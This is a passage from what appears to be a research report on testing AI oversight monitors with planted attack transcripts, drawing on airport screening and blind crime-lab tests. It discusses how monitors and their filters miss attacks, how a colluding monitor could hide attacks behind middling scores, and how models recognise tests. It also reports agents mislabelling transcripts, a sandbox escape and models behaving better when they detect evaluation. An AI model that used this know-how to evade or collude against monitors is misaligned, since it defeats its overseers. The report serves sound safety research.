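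The researchers then drew 600 projected images from 14 X-ray machines at one airport and had 51 other screeners rate them, with at least 12 ratings for each image. After correcting for the extra missed images in the sample, they found that 24 per cent of projections had visible artefacts, 26 per cent showed an implausible scenario, and 34 per cent had one or both problems. Problems appeared in 8 per cent of images when the system projected the item into a bag, suitcase or rucksack, and in 65 per cent when it projected the item onto loose things in a tray. A clumsy insertion is less conspicuous in a crowded bag because it is hard to see which objects lie on top of others.

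These judgements come from people whom the researchers had trained to look for flaws and who had time to do so, so they don't measure how often screeners recognise a projection during a shift. The true number of flaws could also be higher, because the raters could report only what they consciously noticed, and few had seen a real bomb on an X-ray. They had to judge a fake weapon's appearance by comparing it with laptops and shoes.

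Obvious fakes inflate the average hit rate, which was 88 per cent at this airport. If screeners caught every one of the unrealistic third of images, they caught only about 82 per cent of the rest, so their miss rate on realistic images would be 18 per cent, not 12. A few obvious fakes do less harm to deterrence, as long as plenty of realistic ones remain. If real weapons always look realistic and 66 per cent of projected ones do too, a realistic appearance gives a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5 in favour of a real weapon. The live password in the worked example was so damaging because almost no plant had one.

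Riz à Porta and colleagues recommend projecting more items into bags but keeping some on loose belongings so that screeners continue to look there. Another remedy is to prepare whole images in advance, with the weapon already in the bag, and discard any that look wrong. This works only where the screener can't see the actual bag, as with checked luggage. A monitor that reads transcripts usually can't see what they describe either, although one that can look up the files or servers in a transcript may find that they don't exist.

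### Fabricated cases in a Houston crime laboratory

Most crime laboratories test their analysts with declared proficiency tests, which are labelled as tests. In blind proficiency testing, the sample enters the laboratory as ordinary evidence, and the analyst learns that it was a test only afterwards, if at all. This requires the laboratory to make a whole case look real, not just an image. *Implementing blind proficiency testing in forensic laboratories* (Mejia, Cuellar and Salyards, 2020) reports that 10 per cent of US forensic laboratories used blind tests in 2014, down from more than 20 per cent in 2002.

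The Houston Forensic Science Center began testing its analysts with planted cases in 2015. Its quality division, which is separate from the sections that analyse evidence, invents the cases. The staff take names from a fake-name website, street addresses from online maps and case numbers from the police records system (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019, *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*). Police officers let the staff submit requests in the officers' names, and the staff then warn each officer not to expose the test if an analyst calls with a question. For drunk-driving cases the staff buy blood with a known alcohol content, and for drug cases they use substances that the police were about to destroy.

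Between September 2015 and the end of 2018, the division submitted 973 samples. The laboratory had completed 901 of them by then, all satisfactorily, and analysts had recognised 51 as tests. Forty of the 901 were firearms checks that the examiners knew about, so 861 were meant to be blind.

| Section | Blind tests completed | Recognised | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicology | 381 | 13 | 3% |
| Seized drugs | 284 | 31 | 11% |
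| Fingerprint comparison | 107 | 1 | 1% |
| Fingerprint development | 34 | 3 | 9% |
| Firearms | 25 | 3 | 12% |
| Biology, digital, audio and video | 30 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 861 | 51 | 6% |

Many of the clues were unrelated to the evidence. Analysts noticed that the handwriting on a form was too neat for a police officer, that several blood kits had consecutive case numbers, or that the quality division appeared in the record of who had handled an item. Two analysts who sat near each other found they had almost identical drug samples. Other clues came from the evidence. One crowbar had fingerprints where nobody would hold it, and one examiner recognised a gun from the laboratory's own collection. The staff responded by writing more messily, sometimes with the wrong hand, and by giving similar samples to analysts who sat apart.

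The laboratory gives analysts a gift card for spotting a test and charges them a dollar for a wrong guess. They have to explain how they knew, and the quality division uses the explanation to improve the next test. Hundl and colleagues acknowledge that the reward made analysts unusually alert to tests. The 6 per cent figure includes only the tests analysts chose to report, so it leaves out anyone who suspected a test and kept quiet. It probably also includes some lucky guesses. One examiner correctly identified a test because the gun "smelled familiar", although she had never handled it. Separating skill from luck would require knowing how often analysts mistook real cases for tests, which the paper does not report.

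The perfect record is stronger evidence for some sections than for others. The laboratory as a whole had no failures in 810 blind cases, excluding the 51 recognised tests, which puts its plausible failure rate below about 0.4 per cent. The biology section completed only 16 cases, and a section that failed one case in six would still have about a 5 per cent chance of passing all 16.

Realistic tests take staff time to prepare. In 2018 the laboratory aimed for about 71 tests a month, or 5 per cent of its casework, and Hundl and colleagues estimate that such a programme needs at least two full-time staff. That comes to between four and five hours per test, compared with the two hours assumed for each planted attack in the worked example. The staff also contaminated a cocaine sample with methamphetamine by mistake. The analyst who reported both drugs was right, but a tester who trusted the answer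 key too much would have recorded an error.

### A clean record with many inconclusive answers

The laboratory's firearms section shows how much a perfect record can depend on scoring. Its examiners compare bullets and cartridge cases under a microscope to decide whether the same gun fired them. They can report a match (identification), a non-match (elimination) or an inconclusive result, or declare an item unfit for comparison. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) analysed 51 blind cases from December 2015 to June 2021. No examiner reported a match for items from different guns or a non-match for items from the same gun.

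However, examiners gave an inconclusive answer in 225 comparisons where the correct answer was a match or a non-match. The paper reports this as 40.3 per cent, but its total of 558 includes 29 items that examiners should have judged unfit to compare. Without those, the share is 42.5 per cent. Examiners were inconclusive on 31 per cent of true matches and 74 per cent of true non-matches. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, a study of 228 examiners across the United States, also found that inconclusive answers were more common when the items came from different guns.

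The laboratory does not count an inconclusive answer as an error, for good reasons. A damaged bullet may not carry enough marks for anyone to decide, and forcing a decision would produce wrong answers. The staff had also deliberately chosen hard cases, so inconclusive answers may well be less common in ordinary work. But "no unsatisfactory result" then means that examiners were never wrong when they gave a definite answer, which is a much weaker claim than that they usually found the answer.

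A monitor that returns a suspicion score can similarly avoid a definite answer by giving a real attack a middling score, too low to trigger a flag. If a company recorded middling scores as "unsure" and left them out of the miss rate, it could report a low miss rate for a monitor that stopped very few attacks. This practice would also make it easy for a colluding monitor to let an attack through without calling it safe.

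The researchers also had to exclude 12 comparisons from the study because they could no longer tell which gun had fired each bullet. Staff had marked the bullets with an ultraviolet pen to keep track of this, but some had no mark, and on others it rubbed off during the examination.

### Testing the whole process, and catching misconduct

A declared test usually covers one step. For example, a fingerprint examiner might receive two clean prints and decide whether they match. In a real case, someone has to collect the item, store it, label it, send it to the right section, develop the print, compare it and write a report, and an error at any stage can spoil the result. Mejia and colleagues argue that a blind test covers all of these steps because the test item has to go through the same process as real evidence.

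The Houston laboratory found faults this way that no test of an analyst's skill would have revealed. In one blind drug case, the form included a request for a fingerprint examination. The supervisor and the analyst both missed the ticked box, and the analyst went ahead with the drug analysis, which ruined any chance of recovering prints. The laboratory then added a third check. In another case, an analyst captured only part of the text messages on a phone, which led the laboratory to rewrite its instructions. The laboratory still counted every completed case as satisfactory, so the headline figure leaves out the most useful findings.

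This is a reason to add planted attacks to AI monitoring systems at the point where real transcripts enter, before any filtering or summarising. A planted attack given directly to the monitor tests only the monitor, so it would not reveal a failure like the one in Anthropic's scan, where the search missed one set of relevant transcripts.

Analysts also behave differently when they know they are being tested. Mejia and colleagues describe two studies of drug-testing laboratories in the 1970s, one of 24 laboratories and one of 10, in which analysts missed more drugs in blind samples than in declared ones. Analysts raised more false alarms on blind samples in one study and fewer in the other. A 2001 study of two large state laboratories that tested blood for lead also found more errors on blind samples, and its authors suspected that staff took special care with samples they knew were tests.

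Misconduct is the extreme case of this. Mejia and colleagues separate innocent slips, such as swapped digits, from malpractice, which comes from poor training, and from misconduct, which is deliberate. A careful colleague can find slips and malpractice by reviewing the work, but misconduct is harder to find because the person responsible can make the paperwork look right. Suppose an analyst writes up drug results without running the tests. On a declared test she runs them properly and passes. A reviewer sees nothing wrong in her reports on real cases, since nobody knows what was in the samples. But if the quality division slips in a packet of flour and she reports cocaine, the division knows the report is false, however good her paperwork looks.

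The test works because the analyst cheats on everything she believes is real, and she believes the flour is real. It fails if somebody warns her. Mejia and colleagues worry that police officers who are friends with laboratory staff might quietly mention that a particular request is special. The test also fails if she cheats only on certain kinds of cases and the quality division never fabricates one of those.

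### Inspectors without accomplices

The screeners in these studies were not colluding with smugglers, nor were the analysts colluding with suspects. The data therefore help with measuring inspectors and making planted cases realistic, but they are not evidence about collusion. An honest screener who recognises that a gun on the screen is a projected test image still presses the button, and a screener paid by smugglers would do the same to keep a high score. With two or three covert tests per person, the airport could hardly have told the two apart.

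Houston's analysts received a gift card for reporting that they had spotted a test, and their explanations helped improve later tests. A colluding monitor would instead benefit from hiding how it recognizes tests. Developers could reward it for reporting planted cases, but if it reported none, they could not conclude that the cases were convincing.

The Houston laboratory also did not need to hide every difference between its tests and its real cases. Hundl and colleagues explain that it fabricated fingerprint cases only for property and other non-violent crimes, because its procedures would have sent prints from violent crimes to state and federal databases, which hold the fingerprints of its own staff. An examiner who knew this could be certain that a print from a murder was not a test. This hardly matters if examiners are honest, but one who wanted to protect a murderer could use that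 knowledge to do so without failing a single blind test.

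## How AI companies test their monitors with fabricated attack transcripts

Anthropic and OpenAI test their monitors with fabricated attacks, for which the right answer is known. In June 2026 they were the only companies GovAI knew of that had published anything about offline monitoring, in which monitors read agents' transcripts after the fact. The published results give a fair idea of how often a monitor flags a fabricated attack. It is much harder to tell from them whether a person would ever see the flag, or whether the monitor might deliberately fail to flag an attack.

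### Anthropic's flag rates

Anthropic's April 2026 risk update for Claude Mythos Preview gives the most detailed figures. One monitor reads only what the agent writes, including its reasoning, and another also reads the prompts the agent receives. Both ran on Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier and less capable model. Filters and a summarising tool then reduce the flagged transcripts to about 50 that researchers read each week.

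Anthropic tested the second monitor on several collections of transcripts. There are two sets of results because Anthropic had recently switched from a version that gave its verdict immediately to one that reasons in writing first.

| What the monitor read | Flagged, immediate verdict | Flagged, written reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 92% | 100% |
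| Agents pursuing a hidden side task (the SHADE-Arena benchmark) | 94% | 97% |
| Attacks that staff wrote for an internal exercise | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Real internal transcripts with reckless or insecure behaviour | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Attack strategies that a METR staff member devised with medium effort | 5 of 10 | 7.5 of 10 |
| The METR staff member's best strategy | about 0% | about 0% |
| Ordinary internal traffic | 0.3% | 1% |

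Written reasoning raised most of the flag rates, but it also more than tripled the share of ordinary traffic the monitor flagged. If one item in a million contained an attack, a monitor that flags 1 per cent of traffic would produce about 10,000 flags for every attack it caught. That is too many for people to read, so the company needs the filters.

The same monitor scored 100 per cent on one collection and almost nothing on another. A monitor's average score depends on how many hard cases the tester includes, and a policy model trying to evade the monitor would look for the hardest ones. Anthropic doubts that its models could find them. When it asked Mythos Preview and earlier models to guess the monitoring system's most important weaknesses, they did not name the ones the company already knew about. Anthropic therefore treats these gaps as something like a fixed reduction in the share of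 attacks it catches. But a model that planned to use a weakness would have a good reason not to mention it. The METR exercise supports Anthropic's view better, because the monitor scored 14 out of 15 on attacks written by a model that was given varying amounts of detail about the best human strategy.

The monitor that reads only the agent's own writing did worse on synthetic material. Anthropic took a model that lacked the usual training to refuse harmful requests and prompted it to play a misaligned agent. The monitor flagged 72 per cent of the resulting reasoning. In some of the cases it missed, the agent considered a harmful action and then rejected it. These are arguably not attacks, but Anthropic wanted the monitor to catch the clearer ones.

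Anthropic has also tested its monitoring on a model it had trained to misbehave. The model put bugs into code, but only in circumstances that the company's pre-release audit was unlikely to reproduce. The audit missed this behaviour, but the monitoring detected it.

### From a flag to a decision

GovAI objects that Anthropic reported how often its monitors flag fabricated transcripts but not how often those transcripts reach a human reviewer. Later filters can discard a flagged transcript before a reviewer sees it, and then the flag has no effect.

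Suppose a monitor flags 90 per cent of attacks, the filters keep 60 per cent of those, and reviewers escalate 80 per cent of the attacks they see. The share that reaches somebody who can decide what to do is

0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.432,

or about 43 per cent. Of every 100 attacks, the monitor misses 10, the filters discard 36 and the reviewers dismiss about 11. A company that published only its flag rate would report 90 per cent. A perfect monitor would raise the final figure to just 48 per cent, whereas filters that kept 80 per cent of flagged attacks would raise it to 58.

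All of this assumes that the monitor reads every transcript. If it reads a random half, the 43 per cent falls to about 22 per cent. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's risk report, roughly half of the text from Anthropic's standard agent tools reaches the monitor that also reads prompts. Coverage of some other internal traffic is far lower. The blogger also describes an incident in which an unmonitored agent deleted a large number of computing jobs, and staff learned of it from the missing jobs.

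GovAI wants companies to publish the figures that this calculation needs:

1. the share of model outputs that they monitor, for each type of deployment;
2. the share of synthetic attack transcripts that the pipeline sends to human review;
3. the share of those that reviewers escalate;
4. the time between an attack and its detection.

The fifth recommendation is the one already mentioned, that synthetic attacks should resemble real ones.

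Anthropic had begun measuring the second figure by April. The company inserted the five attacks from its internal exercise into a day of real traffic, and the later stages passed four of them on to researchers. With only five attacks, the true share could be anywhere from about 28 to 99 per cent. Anthropic had not run a similar test on the filters behind its other monitor, and it regularly changed the filters without measuring how many attacks they would then discard. The later stages also failed to surface two real incidents that the monitor had flagged, in each of which Mythos Preview deleted large numbers of computing jobs by mistake. Anthropic thinks this was probably because the filters focus on the most dangerous kinds of misbehaviour.

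*Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a blogger's commentary on the August document, concludes that the first filter stage mostly does an excellent job but the second loses many real positives, in two cases most of them. The second stage can still be worthwhile, because it cuts false alarms about 185-fold. If a filter kept 40 per cent of attacks and one false alarm in 185, the odds that any remaining item was an attack would be 74 times higher. Reviewers who have time for only 50 items a week would find far more attacks with the filter than without it.

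thezvi points out that it is tolerable for the filters to lose attacks at random, but a real problem if the losses are predictable. With a 43 per cent chance of exposure per attack, a policy model that attacks three times has an 82 per cent chance of exposing itself at least once, provided the losses are independent. If the filters always discard its particular kind of attack, it can keep attacking indefinitely without being exposed.

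Anthropic's case for offline monitoring also relies on repeated attacks. The company expects a model that attacks at all to do so more than once, and supports this with a short calculation. Suppose the model attacks with probability *p* at each of *n* good opportunities, independently each time. The chance of exactly one attack is

*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹.

The chance that the model attacks exactly once in *n* opportunities is highest when *p*, its chance of attacking at each one, is 1/*n*. That maximum is 44 per cent for three opportunities and falls towards 37 per cent as the number grows. So with three or more opportunities, the model is more likely than not to either not attack at all or attack at least twice.

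Much of that probability comes from the case where the model never attacks. With many opportunities and *p* at 1/*n*, the chance of no attack is 37 per cent and the chance of two or more is only 26 per cent. If the model attacks at all, there is a 58 per cent chance that it does so exactly once. Anthropic adds that a model is unlikely to tune its attack rate perfectly, but at any lower rate, a model that attacks is even more likely to do so only once. The argument works for a model that attacks fairly often, but for one that waits for a rare opportunity, the 43 per cent chance on a single attempt is more relevant.

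The last step, human review, can also fail. Anthropic also uses automated monitors to find flaws in the environments where it trains its models. Some reviewers there dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for too long. The company is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. Those flags concerned training environments rather than agents' actions, so the 80 per cent in the example remains a guess.

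### OpenAI's comparison with staff reports

OpenAI's main published figures come from real traffic. According to IT Brief Australia, the company said it had monitored tens of millions of internal coding trajectories (records of everything an agent did on a task) over five months. No real conversation triggered the highest severity level, which is meant for behaviour such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 triggered moderate alerts, which OpenAI's safety and security teams reviewed. The monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and others they had not.

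GovAI objects that the monitor's agreement with employees means little if employees catch only obvious misbehaviour. Suppose there were 100 incidents, 20 blatant and 80 subtle. Employees report the 20 blatant ones, and the monitor flags those plus ten of the subtle ones. The monitor has then matched every employee report and found 50% more incidents, yet it has missed 70 of the 100. The comparison does rule out a monitor that overlooks what any attentive employee would notice, which is useful to know about a new system.

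Many of the moderate alerts came from deliberate tests by OpenAI staff. This is evidence that the system can flag fabricated misbehaviour and pass it on to the people who investigate it. Calculating a detection rate would require knowing how many tests the staff ran, including those that raised no alert.

The absence of top-severity alerts covers only internal coding work. OpenAI later disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed testing environment during an evaluation. Anthropic admits that its monitoring work had neglected evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, where it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has since extended offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its most capable agents. Saved logs also let a company find some of the incidents it missed. After finding its fourth incident of unauthorised access, Anthropic widened its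 search to roughly 481 million transcripts.

### Has anyone tested for a monitor that lies?

The flag rates above measure how often a monitor errs, and a colluding monitor that recognised the planted attacks could score just as well.

Anthropic has published one set of tests for monitors that lie. As part of the April update, it had Mythos Preview act as the monitor in situations where a misaligned model might deliberately overlook bad behaviour by another copy of itself. Anthropic observed nothing concerning. It describes the tests as several investigations with small samples and gives no count. Even 20 tests with no sign of collusion would be consistent with a monitor that colludes at random in about 14 per cent of such cases.

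Anthropic also acknowledges that the scenarios, which a model wrote, were "likely not particularly realistic". Grading was largely automatic, but the grader was Opus 4.6, so Mythos Preview did not grade its own work. The tests also didn't directly measure the monitor that was watching Anthropic's agents in April, because that monitor was Opus 4.6, not Mythos Preview.

Anthropic gives further reasons to think collusion is unlikely. Researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts that Claude models had scored during training and behavioural tests. They chose a substantial minority of these at random or by other methods independent of the scores. They found few important misses and no sign of deliberate tampering. Such reading can expose a monitor that covers up common misbehaviour, but it would rarely find an attack that occurs once in a million transcripts. Anthropic also read some of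 the internal monitors' written reasoning and believes that the monitors report what they notice, though a monitor can recognise something without including it in its reasoning.

OpenAI has acknowledged the problem but has not published a comparable test. When a reader asked whether a scheming model would decline to report itself, a member of the monitoring team agreed that the company needs to watch for collusion and measure it. The team member thought the most capable models were still the right monitors for now, partly because most of the misbehaviour OpenAI sees comes from an obsession with completing the task. Other monitors, including older models, also read each trajectory. This is a sensible precaution because they might report what a colluding monitor leaves out, but it doesn't test whether any of the monitors would collude.

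There is some evidence from outside the companies' monitoring systems that a model can deliberately falsify a judgement. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, a group that includes Anthropic researchers, describe high-stakes simulations in which AI agents mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened next. These case studies show that current models can do this, but the scenarios were constructed, so they don't show how often a working monitor would.

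### Why the companies keep some details private

Anthropic published coverage rates and test scores but withheld descriptions of the monitoring system's known weaknesses. The company says it wants to keep these descriptions out of search results and future models' training data. It redacted other passages to protect intellectual property or public safety. Anthropic concedes that its defences depend significantly on obscurity and would work less well against a model that had detailed instructions for getting around them.

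ai.rud.is calls the decision reasonable but still counts it as a gap in transparency. An outsider has to take Anthropic's word for how serious the weaknesses are. The METR staff member who spent three weeks attacking the system found several new ones, some of which the company has since fixed, and none was as severe as those it already knew about. That speaks well of Anthropic's own search for flaws, but it also means that the worst known weaknesses are ones the public cannot assess.

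Most of what GovAI asks for would not add much to this risk. The fact that 60 per cent of flagged test attacks reach a reviewer would barely help a policy model evade a monitor. Coverage by type of deployment is more sensitive because it shows where monitoring is thin, but Anthropic has already published a good deal of that. Companies should probably guard the fabricated transcripts most closely, because a later monitor could learn to recognise them if they got into training data.

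## Whether models can tell planted attacks from real ones

A planted attack tests a monitor only if the monitor takes it for a real one. No published experiment seems to have measured how often monitors can tell planted attacks from real ones when shown a mix of both. Researchers have instead measured evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell when it is being tested. Most of their results come from models performing tasks themselves. Only some of these results apply to monitors, which read records of another model's work.

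### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

The most direct method is to ask the models. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, to 12 models. Each model answered up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether it showed a real person trying to solve an actual problem. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The researchers used these scores to calculate the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The models' AUROCs were between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three commercial developers did better than its predecessors.

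Asking a model whether a transcript is a test can give misleading results, because the question may make the model suspicious of everything. If suspicion rises equally for all transcripts, their order stays the same and AUROC is unaffected, but it may rise more for ambiguous real transcripts. The wording also matters, and a set of questions that suited one model could lower another's score by up to 0.08. The most serious problem for studying collusion is that the model may lie. Li and colleagues point out that nobody has tested whether models answer these questions honestly.

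Researchers can also read the reasoning a model writes while it works and count how often it mentions a test. This avoids leading questions but misses any awareness the model doesn't write down. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) took 3,000 samples from each of six models and found no stated awareness in more than 93.9 per cent of the samples, although the models' internal activations separated test prompts from real ones. Anthropic similarly reports that evaluation awareness in its Mythos 5 model is significant and "not always verbalized". OpenAI warns that this kind of reasoning may not stay legible during training. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi predicts that later Claude models will recognise more tests and mention fewer of them, partly because the recognition will become too obvious to write down.

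A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, using examples of known tests and known real use. It therefore doesn't depend on what the model writes. Outsiders can't train one for most commercial models because they have no access to the activations. A probe can also pick up a difference that the model never uses. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, the examples of real use came from a public collection of chats. Chat requests and test questions differ in many ways, so a probe might learn to tell them apart even if the model has nothing like a belief about being in a test. Stronger evidence comes from experiments that Li and colleagues cite, in which researchers amplified or removed the relevant pattern in the activations and the model's behaviour on safety tests changed.

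### What the 2025 studies found

Three researchers wanted to build honeypots that a scheming model would believe. For *Do models know when they are being evaluated?* (2025), they each rated 198 prompts and transcripts for realism, then asked several models about the same material using 162 different wordings. They report in their summary an average correlation of 0.8 between the models' ratings and their own, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In the detailed results for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the correlation is about 0.8 for transcripts of agents but only about 0.6 for chats.

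That figure measures agreement with the impressions of three people, who often disagreed with one another. It still suggests that much of what looks fake to an engineer fabricating attacks will also look fake to the model. Placeholder file names such as "foo/bar.py" and oversimplified tools made agent transcripts less convincing, while a user who changed the requirements halfway through made them more convincing.

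A reader with access to Anthropic's internal coding traffic tried two of the questions on Claude Sonnet 4. With the first wording, the model called 94 of 100 random prompts real on all three attempts, and the remaining six looked like they might have been tests. With the second wording, the model mistook far more real prompts for tests, including obviously ordinary work.

The project grew into a larger study by Needham and colleagues (2025), *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, which used 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and nine leading models. Li and colleagues report that the best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent transcripts. They also cite Nguyen and colleagues (2025), who found that linear probes could distinguish tests from real use using the activations of Llama-3.3-70B.

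### Building tests from real prompts, tools and code

By 2026 researchers were using these measurements to make tests more convincing. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) worked on Petri, an open-source tool in which one model audits another. The auditor plays the user and makes up the results of the target model's commands. Previously it also had to invent the system prompt (the standing instructions given at the start), the tools and the code, and these often showed that the scenario was a test. The researchers gave the auditor a library of real examples of all three to copy or adapt.

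They measured the effect by showing a judge model two transcripts, one from an audit and one from real coding work, and asking which was more realistic. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the audit. It is 0 per cent if the judge always spots the audit and 50 per cent if the judge can't tell the two apart. When Sonnet 4.5 rated transcripts one at a time, it sometimes confidently called real coding work a test, so the researchers preferred pairs, where a general tendency to suspect tests has no effect.

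The experiment used five scenarios, with ten audits of each. In every scenario the target had to fix a bug, but one of the tests was impossible to pass honestly, and the user had asked the target not to change the tests. Sonnet 4.5 served as auditor, target and judge. The average win rate was 4.6 per cent with the standard tool and rose to 32.8 per cent with real prompts, tools and code.

Complaints in the judge's reasoning that the audit was "too clean" became much less common, and complaints about unrealistic users and artificial pressure also fell. Complaints about inconsistent tool results rose slightly, probably because the auditor found it harder to keep track of a more complicated environment.

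The extra realism had little effect on the target's behaviour. Sonnet 4.5 cheated about as often as before, and the older Sonnet 3.7 cheated slightly more, with wide error bars. Kissane and colleagues caution that some models might change their behaviour only when they are more than 99 per cent sure whether they are in a test or in real use. A colluding monitor with a lot to lose might be just as careful.

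In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) distinguish two reasons a test can look like a test. Awareness of being tested is environment-driven when something in the simulation looks wrong, such as a tool result, and task-driven when the situation itself is suspicious. The researchers reran coding tasks from the work of their colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in a simulation modelled closely on Anthropic's coding tool. Judges could hardly tell the reruns from the originals. Most did worse than chance, and the best was right 62 per cent of the time. But when the simulated task offered a chance to sabotage AI safety research, every judge found it more test-like than the real work.

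Kissane and colleagues had the same problem with a scenario in which the target learns that it will be shut down and could prevent it. Using real resources left the win rate near zero, and rewriting the scenario helped more.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the highest win rate. OpenAI took past internal coding tasks, kept each real conversation up to the final turn, and had Astra produce a new final turn with simulated tools. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as judge, mistook the new version for the original 42.6 per cent of the time.

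| Simulated material | Judge picks it as the real one |
|---|---|
| Impossible-test audits, standard tool | 4.6% |
| Impossible-test audits with real prompts, tools and code | 32.8% |
| Shutdown scenario with real resources | near 0% |
| Shutdown scenario, rewritten | 15.0% |
| Shutdown scenario, rewritten, with real resources | 19.3% |
| Ordinary coding tasks, rerun in a simulation (best judge) | 38% |
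| Ordinary coding tasks, only the final turn simulated | 42.6% |

The judges and the real transcripts differ from row to row, so small differences between rows aren't meaningful. The large gap is between ordinary work and dangerous situations.

### Why scheming tests are hard to disguise

*It's hard to make scheming evals look realistic for LLMs* (2025) reports an attempt to disguise a benchmark from Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception. In a typical scenario, an agent reads an internal company memo and learns that the managers want something different from the goal it was given. It also learns that a monitoring system will shut it down if it disobeys, and it finds the file that controls the monitoring. The benchmark tests whether the agent switches the monitoring off.

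Claude 3.7 Sonnet, acting as judge, put the probability that these scenarios were tests at 0.9 to 0.98. An automated loop then passed the judge's reasons to an editor model, which rewrote the scenario to remove them, and the judge scored it again. The probability didn't fall, even after three to five rounds, when the scenarios had changed so much that they barely worked as tests. Doubling the length twice, adding typos and jargon, softening the dilemma and changing the user's goal a second time lowered the probability to 0.8 to 0.9. The project's own real prompts mostly scored 0.1 to 0.35.

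In its reasons, the judge mentioned a contradiction between the agent's instructions in 97 per cent of cases, threats against the AI in 89 per cent, and references to monitoring in 83 per cent. This explains the failure, because an editor can't remove the contradiction without removing what the benchmark tests. When the editor was allowed to remove it, the judge began to accept the scenarios as real.

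One reader objected that a small drop might mean a scenario was close to passing, because they had found in similar work that recent Claude models tend to give either a high or a low probability, with little in between. Another suggested that models treat any high-stakes dilemma as a test, which is an accurate rule of thumb at present. The project's author agreed that this fitted the results.

### What the newest models notice

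The system cards of late 2026 show evaluation awareness rising. OpenAI found signs of it in Astra's written reasoning in 9.6 per cent of the replayed coding tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate in the original traffic, which came from several models, was 0.76 per cent. Apollo Research tested Astra in environments it had constructed itself and found evaluation awareness in 41.1 per cent of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6 per cent at the highest. GPT-5.5 had reached 27.7 per cent at the lower setting. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour in its tests was not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

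The 9.6 and 41.1 per cent figures come from the same model on different material. Differences in reasoning effort and scoring may explain some of the gap, but it fits the earlier finding that contrived situations are much easier to recognise than ordinary work.

Anthropic has started to measure whether a model's awareness of being evaluated affects what it does. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internals reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence links the awareness to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. The post criticises Anthropic for not estimating whether the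 awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, and the 43 per cent is hard to use without that estimate.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) suggests that telling a model it is in a benchmark can greatly reduce cheating. In a honeypot environment that tempted models to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs. When one added line described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same line cut Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment took a couple of days and covered one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

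Older and broader evidence is consistent with this. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Faking*, began the written reasoning of 17 models with a statement that they were being evaluated. The average rate of safe answers rose by 33 per cent, and QwQ-32B's rate rose from 9 to 98 per cent.

A model that notices a test does not always do better on it. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, who compared how six models did on a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar situations from real coding work. All six did worse on the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. Models that correctly guessed what the test measured succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time, compared with 22.8 per cent for those that assumed it measured resistance to malicious instructions. The researchers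 say they matched the test and real cases only approximately.

### Can developers keep tests realistic?

Developers have some advantages in making planted attacks realistic. They own the logs, tools and code, and they can try a test on a judge model before they use it. The judge has an easier job than a model at work, because it is asked directly whether it is seeing a test and often has a real transcript to compare. Li and colleagues argue that a model that can't recognise a test when asked to is unlikely to do so unprompted. Better models also write better tests. Kissane and colleagues found that audits run by Opus 4.5 were more realistic than those run by the smaller Haiku 4.5.

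OpenAI is less hopeful. According to Infobae, the company says that each generation of models recognises tests better, and that an environment that convinced one generation may look artificial to the next. Even replays of real conversations can fail to convince a model, because the simulated tools may give inconsistent answers. A developer who uses last year's model to judge whether a test looks real could easily miss a clue that this year's model will find. If the judge is a copy of the untrusted model, it might pretend to be fooled.

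For ordinary work, developers can copy an environment well enough that judges do little better than chance at telling it from the real one, at least for now. Nobody has shown the same for scenarios that threaten a model or offer it power. How much this matters depends on what the same situation would look like in deployment. Souly and colleagues argue that if the tasks in a test match those in deployment, a suspicious task will look equally suspicious in both, and the test remains a fair guide to behaviour. That argument is useful to anyone who fabricates attacks to test a monitor.

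### Reading a finished transcript

A model doing a task can investigate its surroundings by opening another file, running a command twice or asking the user a question, and each response could contain a mistake that reveals the simulation. In UK AISI tests described in the OpenAI card, Astra sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies in the simulated environment. A monitor usually gets a fixed transcript, and without tools of its own it can only find mistakes that are already in the text.

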